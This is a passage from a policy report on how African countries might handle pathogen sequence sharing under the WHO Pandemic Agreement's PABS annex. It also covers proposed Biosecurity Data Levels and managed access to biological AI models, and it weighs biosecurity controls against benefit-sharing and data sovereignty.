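The same programme also provides good evidence for the value of local sequencing. National laboratories in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which AFROSCREEN and other programmes had equipped, helped identify clade Ib, a new branch of the mpox virus that was spreading between people. Their work contributed to the evidence for declaring an international emergency in August 2024.

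AFROSCREEN laboratories gave their full results first to national health authorities, which decided what to release. The programme also encouraged depositing coronavirus sequences in GISAID. Governments can therefore control release without owning an archive, but they have little say over what users do with the data afterwards or what users owe in return.

### Two designs for sharing pathogens

Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO member states adopted in May 2025, sets out a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system that puts rapid sharing of pathogens and fair sharing of benefits on an equal footing. *Negotiating Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS)* summarises the main benefit: in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would reserve up to 20% of their relevant production for WHO, 10% as donations and the rest for purchase at affordable prices. Governments left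 the details to an annex, which they are still negotiating.

In July 2026 the Africa Group, which negotiates for African states, proposed a Federated Model, and the European Union proposed a Hybrid Model. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, recognised sequence databases and binding contracts, according to Buder (2026) in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a report for Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. Both would also give each sample a permanent identifier that stays linked to any sequence made from the sample.

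Under the Federated Model, the data stay in national or regional databases. Users register once, accept the terms and receive a single credential. A central catalogue sends each request to the database that holds the sequence, and the user runs the analysis there, in a secure online workspace. Users can take away only the results, unless the country that supplied the raw sequences agrees to let them download those too. Manufacturers must sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before they get access.

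The Hybrid Model starts from the fact that scientists already share sequences on many platforms. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026) give the most detailed account in *WHO: Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system*. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group that opposes the European plan, so their description deserves some caution. WHO would recognise both registered-access databases and open ones that allow anonymous downloads. Countries could share by a green, orange or red route. Users would owe no benefits on the green route. On the orange route they would promise to sign a contract with WHO later, and on the red route they would sign it before getting access. A binding shipping agreement would cover physical samples on every route.

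### From a genome to a vaccine

Suppose a laboratory in Kampala sequences a new virus that later causes a pandemic, and a company uses the sequence to design a vaccine.

Under the Federated Model, the genome stays in a Ugandan or regional database, and the catalogue lists it. The company registers, signs its contract with WHO and accepts any extra terms that Uganda has set. It then works with the genome in the online workspace, or on its own computers if Uganda permits a download. If it makes 100 million doses, it must donate 10 million to WHO and sell WHO another 10 million at cost.

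Under the Hybrid Model, what the company owes depends on the route it uses to get the genome. On the green route, it can download the genome from an open database without giving its name, and it owes no doses. On the orange route, it gets the genome by promising to sign a contract later. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan say the European Union has proposed no deadline for signing and no penalty for failing to sign. On the red route, the company signs the contract before it gets the genome and owes whatever the contract specifies.

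Uganda could therefore insist on a contract under either model. But viruses cross borders, and under the Hybrid Model a second country might upload a nearly identical genome by the green route a week later. The company could use that genome and owe nothing, so a country would gain little if it were the only one to choose the red route.

Under either model, WHO would distribute the doses among countries, so Uganda might not receive any. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group and several other states, has demanded "tangible" benefits for the countries that supply samples and data, but the 20% reserve alone would not guarantee them.

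The limit on raw downloads is probably the weakest part of the Federated Model. Vaccine designers need the sequence of the gene they target, and even a list of mutations can reveal a whole genome, as in GISAID's dispute over a dashboard. Many useful results would therefore reveal the underlying data. Family trees raise a different problem, because the software has to compare genomes from many countries with one another.

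Benefit sharing does not depend on the limit on downloads. A company that signs a contract and then downloads a file still owes the doses. GISAID already lets registered users download data, and according to Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, Pathoplexus told negotiators that registration need not conflict with open access. The Africa Group could give up the limit and still know who had used the data, but it would lose some control, which many of its members value for its own sake.

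### Would contracts slow research?

The European Union and other industrialised countries oppose contracts that would apply in full to every user from the earliest stages of research, whether or not a product results. According to Buder, they argue that such contracts could delay research, burden small companies and drive scientists and firms to get pathogens outside the system. The drug industry's international federation goes further, warning against treating pathogens as "sovereign or monetizable resources" and saying that voluntary collaboration has worked best, according to Cullinan's *Tense Start to Final Pandemic Agreement Talks* (2026).

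Delay is a real concern, because work on the first COVID-19 tests and vaccines began from a genome that anyone could download, and a few weeks of legal argument in January 2020 would have set that work back. In response, the African proposal cites a European network for genomic data that runs a similar system across 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. That figure covers the computing, but not the time lawyers need to agree a contract or a ministry needs to settle its extra terms. A better reply is that users need to register only once, so a vaccine company could sign a contract years before an outbreak and lose no time in the emergency. Each country's power to add its own terms is harder to defend, because a company can't agree in advance to terms that nobody has written yet.

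The Africa Group bases its case against the Hybrid Model on what happened during COVID-19. In Cullinan's *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (2026), Algeria warns that "parallel channels" would preserve arrangements that failed during the pandemic. In *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System*, Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026) argue on legal grounds that equal footing rules out an annex that obliges states to share pathogens but lets users choose whether to join. Lawyers quoted by Muhoozi (2026) in *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model* add that anonymous access would make it hard to trace users and hold them to their commitments.

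The critics seem to be right about anonymity. Anonymity saves a user a few minutes of registration, but WHO would have to work out afterwards who had used a sequence. Finch, who favours a hybrid system, also wants enforceable obligations and identifiers that show how people use the data.

The European Union's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has complained of a "transactional approach". Indonesia's delegate, speaking for the Group for Equity, a bloc of 33 mostly developing countries that includes South Africa, replied that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). In May 2026 the World Health Assembly told negotiators to develop legally binding contracts, which makes a purely voluntary system hard to justify, but it did not settle when a company must sign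 one.

### Enforcing obligations at the point of sale

Both models attach a company's obligations to its use of the PABS system. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, thinks this is a mistake. Companies will often be able to get a pathogen elsewhere, as with COVID-19, which spread so widely that samples were easy to find. A company that never uses the system has little reason to accept its obligations. Tracing a product back to the sequences used to make it is also unreliable, especially when a company has designed the product with an AI model trained on millions of sequences, because nobody can show which sequences contributed.

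Love proposes that governments require any manufacturer that wants to register or sell a pandemic product to show that it has a contract with WHO. In the Kampala example, the company would owe the doses whether it had used the Ugandan genome, another country's genome or a sample from a hospital in Paris. Researchers could still share sequences freely. Countries could also keep registration and permanent identifiers, since the proposal does not exclude them.

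This seems a better way to secure doses than either model, but it would shift leverage from African governments, which control the first sequences from outbreaks on their territory, to the mostly rich countries with the most valuable markets for a new vaccine. Those countries' governments would have to threaten to keep a product from their own citizens during a pandemic. Love concedes that governments could ignore the rule, and reports that some countries do not want to enforce the allocations or doubt that others would. The African negotiators have good reason to be wary of relying on the rule alone. Point-of-sale rules also do little for laboratories that want credit or a say in how others use their data.

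### Bilateral agreements and the talks

Some countries have already agreed to share pathogens outside PABS. In *A Closer Look*, Patnaik (2026) introduces excerpts on specimens and biological data from the United States' public agreements with Nigeria and Zambia. Nigeria and Zambia both belong to the Africa Group, whose proposal describes federated access as "the only route". A bilateral agreement might include its own benefits, so it would not necessarily leave a country worse off. But if it allowed US agencies to pass sequences to companies, those companies could avoid signing with WHO.

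Governments cannot open the Pandemic Agreement for signature until they finish the annex. At the eighth round of talks, in September 2026, they came close to agreeing that a country that detects a dangerous pathogen should assess the risk, notify WHO and make samples and sequences available with permanent identifiers. They did not agree on whether this would be a legal duty. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO: WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, quotes a delegate from a developing country who refused to accept a duty to share while developed countries rejected contracts and benefits at the early stages of an outbreak.

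The ninth round ended on 13 November, again without agreement. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, saw considerable progress on access and benefits. Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments recommitted to finishing the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, a year after the original deadline.

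## AI tools built on pathogen data and who may use them

Companies use pathogen sequences to design vaccines, and developers now also use them to train biological AI models. These models learn from large collections of genomes, proteins or laboratory results to predict or design biological properties. When a health ministry finds a new variant, a good model might give it an early prediction of whether existing vaccines will still work. But Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that someone could also misuse such a model to help design a more harmful virus.

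Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to restrict a narrow part of the data. Models trained without viral data do worse on tasks involving viruses, so control over the data gives some control over what the models can do. In *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University said it was practical to start with data because the most worrying data are expensive to produce and come from few laboratories. Academic developers, by contrast, routinely release their models openly, and restrictions on models have made little progress. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that nobody can withdraw the data once they are on the open web.

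### The Biosecurity Data Levels

Pannu is one of the scientists and lawyers behind the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), a proposed five-tier scale for restricting pathogen data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Science*, argued for restrictions. More than 100 researchers had endorsed an earlier appeal against the use of AI for bioweapons, which called for data controls in general. Axios incorrectly reported that they had endorsed the BDL framework.

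Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a workshop paper from the same group, define the tiers by what an AI model could learn from the data:

| Level | What it covers | Main check on users |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | None, though the host may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | Genomes, proteins and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of use |
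| BDL-2 | Data on host range, survival in the environment and evasion of tests, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, for families that could cause human pandemics | Screening before access |

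Each level adds controls to those of the level below. At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a secure computing environment. They would send their code to the data, and the host would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, a platform for patient records in England, already works this way, though it does not train large AI models.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. These would cover only newly created data, so the millions of coronavirus genomes already on GISAID and GenBank would not be affected. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body, which would meet much of what critics have asked of GISAID.

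The group favors narrow rules, arguing that open data have served science well and that governments might impose cruder restrictions in a panic if nobody has agreed on better ones beforehand. Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that the top two levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most. No comprehensive count exists to check either figure against.

The 99% figure, even if correct, covers all of biology. At an African public health laboratory that sequences measles, mpox and influenza, nearly all new viral data would fall under BDL-1 or above, while cholera and tuberculosis genomes, which are bacterial, would stay at BDL-0. BDL-1 is a light restriction, which Pannu describes as little more than an account and a check that the user is a legitimate researcher, and GISAID's users already register. But it would end anonymous downloads of new viral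 genomes wherever the rules applied, so the open-data campaigners of 2021 would lose their argument over access for reasons unrelated to credit.

### An unfamiliar variant

Suppose that, before anyone has declared an outbreak, a laboratory in Lilongwe, Malawi, sequences an unfamiliar variant of a virus that infects people, and the BDL rules apply. The genome alone falls in BDL-1, so the laboratory can share it with registered users the same day.

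The laboratory then tests whether antibodies from people who have recovered or been vaccinated still block the variant. These measurements of immune escape fall in BDL-3. If the virus belongs to a family that could cause a human pandemic, and the variant escapes immunity better than known strains do, the measurements fall in BDL-4. Fewer people may therefore see the data when the result is more alarming. The laboratory could presumably still announce its conclusion, but other scientists would need approval before they could check it.

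The rules might also cover some ordinary surveillance data. The workshop paper lists "transmission rate data linked to viral variants" under BDL-3 and comparisons of how tests perform on different variants under BDL-2. Such signals first alerted South African scientists to Omicron. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary and want the final rules to specify quantities of data. A sensible minimum quantity would probably exempt most early warnings, since a few dozen test results are little use for training a model.

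Who could lift the restriction depends on which version of the proposal governments adopt. The workshop paper recommends that "policymakers" remove restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. The *Science* article would leave the decision to expert panels set up by governments. Omicron would have qualified under either version because it was a variant of a virus already causing a pandemic. The Lilongwe variant would qualify only once someone decided that there was an outbreak.

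An American board would have no direct authority over a laboratory in Malawi, but its rules could still apply there through a US grant or a US database, or if Malawi copied them. Bloomfield and colleagues say the scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. If Malawi did so, its own panel could release data held in Malawi, but a copy in an American repository would have to wait for the American decision. The workshop paper gives no role in that decision to the country that found the variant, to WHO or to a regional body such as Africa CDC.

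Stephen Turner, of the University of Virginia, applied a similar test to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Early studies of how the spike protein binds to human cells and evades antibodies would probably have fallen in BDL-3 or BDL-4. Moderna and BioNTech were using such research to choose vaccine candidates before WHO declared a pandemic in March 2020. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and it might not have met by then. Turner admires the proposal but thinks the exception must work quickly and without committee deliberation.

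There are two reasonable replies to Turner. First, approved researchers would keep their access throughout, so a vaccine company could get approval years before it needed the data. Second, Pannu points out that designing the COVID-19 vaccines took very little time compared with testing, making and distributing them. Both replies are of little help to the laboratory in Lilongwe if it has no approval when the outbreak begins.

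An automatic exception, perhaps starting when a government notifies WHO of an outbreak, would avoid the wait. But it would also release the most hazardous measurements permanently, because nobody could withdraw them afterward. Admitting more users in an emergency would be safer than opening the data to everyone. That only works if African laboratories can get onto the approved list, and the same is true of managed access to AI tools.

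### Who counts as a trusted user

Carter and Butchello's framework, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, sorts biological AI models into four risk levels. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact would be at level 1, and anyone could download it. A model trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data would be at level 4.

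For the riskier tools, a developer would check that users have an institutional affiliation, then that they belong to the scientific community, and at level 4 that they have a specific project. Evidence could include publications, conference papers, identity documents and grants. The checks drop by one level if the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it over the internet. The developer can then watch for misuse, and laboratories without powerful computers can still use the model. This could suit African public health laboratories, most of which lack computing power, better than a free download.

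The checks are a bigger obstacle. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A ministry laboratory, for example, may do excellent surveillance but publish almost nothing. The framework lets such applicants give a "reasonable explanation" instead, and one expert interviewed for it wanted a person, not just software, to assess the answers. This is sensible, but it gives the assessor a lot of discretion.

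Managed access is also expensive. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Turner doubts that academic laboratories will adopt it, because hosting a model costs money for years and promotion committees reward open releases. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms. One of their interviewees warned that scientists outside the United States might have difficulty joining a platform run by the US government.

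### CEPI's engine and the Nairobi workshop

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans to use managed access in its Pandemic Preparedness Engine. This AI platform is meant to link tasks from pathogen surveillance to vaccine design and regulatory paperwork. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen describe a federated data system and stricter checks for riskier data and tools. (Carter, a CEPI consultant, also co-wrote the NTI framework.) The same access controls would protect licensed data and data covered by international sharing agreements. In principle, the engine could therefore enforce terms set by an African government or by PABS, as well as rules about misuse.

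CEPI and WHO's regional office for Africa discussed the engine and other AI tools at a workshop in Nairobi on 3–4 March 2026. According to Carter and Olsen, participants wanted decisions about trusted users and legitimate institutions to take account of context and respect equitable access. They also wanted "representative, transparent, and trusted" bodies to oversee those decisions. African scientists have sought similar representation at GISAID.

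CEPI says it will set clear, objective criteria in advance. That should make decisions faster and less arbitrary, but it may be hard to also consider context, as the participants asked. For example, an objective rule requiring three publications would exclude many of the people who run outbreak laboratories. A better rule might accept a health ministry's confirmation that the laboratory does public health work, as long as someone checked that the confirmation was reliable.

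CEPI's *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness* also describes a planned network of computing hubs that would let researchers in different regions use the engine. Technical development has only just begun, so no users have been admitted yet. CEPI says it is developing a governance approach, but the Nairobi request will have little effect until African institutions have a vote on who may use the engine.

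### Access to frontier models

The leading AI companies already decide who may use their strongest models for biology. Tarre reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had launched GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research, for qualified US customers only (*OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). By June, OpenAI had opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

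An African institution can apply for access, but OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that the institution needs an Enterprise or Business agreement and then separate approval, and that a plan for academic laboratories is limited to US universities. OpenAI also offers vetted organisations wider use of its mainstream models for biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists public-health preparedness among the beneficial uses, which should help a national public health institute more than a small university group without a contract.

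Anthropic has been more restrictive. In September 2026, R&D World described Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, as invitation-only and open to selected US organisations. Life scientists can now apply through the programme to use Anthropic's strongest biology model, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists no restriction by country. African applicants may therefore qualify, but the lack of a listed restriction does not confirm that they do.

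Researchers without approval get less help with the work that outbreak laboratories do. In August, Anthropic's general model Fable 5 was passing virology requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research". The company had good reason for caution, since the same help could be used to cause harm. But if American laboratories get exemptions first, a virologist in Malawi will face these restrictions for longer.

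Even approved users depend on the US government for access. US export controls suspended access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, until 30 June 2026. HLTH (2026) reported that access to Fable 5 then resumed worldwide, while access to Mythos 5 resumed first for approved US organisations. An African laboratory that built its outbreak analysis around such a model could lose access through no fault of its own, as Nextstrain lost its data feed from GISAID.

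### Security and sovereignty

Africa CDC and African scientists seem to have said very little in public about the Biosecurity Data Levels or restrictions on AI tools. The nearest thing to an African position comes from the Nairobi workshop, but CEPI's account of it attributes no view to a named participant. This report therefore infers what African institutions would want from these rules partly from their statements about sequence data.

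African scientists and Africa CDC would probably accept much of the proposed system of access controls. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to sensitive data but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it". African negotiators also object to anonymous access, because it lets companies avoid benefit sharing. The secure environments proposed for BDL-3 and BDL-4 resemble the online workspaces in the Africa Group's Federated Model. The health data framework that African Union states validated in October aims for governance that is "secure" and "sovereign", according to allAfrica.

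African countries also have a strong interest in preventing misuse. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that gaps in health care leave the Global South especially vulnerable to biological threats. It found that only 27% of 141 Global South countries had national AI strategies, and that none of those strategies addressed biosecurity. The African Union's draft AI policy did not address it either. African governments will have less influence over the rules other countries write if they have none of their own.

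The most likely disagreement is over who decides on access to data. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss a case for US leadership based on the fact that most high-tier data are generated in the United States. This is a good reason for the United States to regulate its own laboratories first, but a weaker one for letting an American board decide when the world may see measurements from Malawi. Important findings on immune escape can also come from African laboratories, as South African scientists have already shown with BA.4 and BA.5.

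The two agendas also have different purposes, since biosecurity checks screen for users who are likely to cause harm and benefit-sharing contracts set out what users owe. A reputable vaccine company could pass every BDL check, train a model on African data and owe nothing. Under the proposal, models trained on the most hazardous data would also stay restricted, so the laboratory that supplied the data might need permission to use the resulting model. Access logs could help with both purposes because they would record which company had used which dataset, though not how much that dataset contributed to a product.

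African control would not guarantee safety either, because under the Federated Model a government could allow downloads of data that a biosecurity panel would keep closed, or approve a careless user. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that research agencies outside the United States could write their own initial rules. Africa CDC could write similar rules for AGARI, with a standing panel to classify hazardous data and decide on outbreak exceptions. The agency would also need secure computing powerful enough to train AI models, which Bloomfield and colleagues consider so expensive that they want Congress to fund it in the United States.
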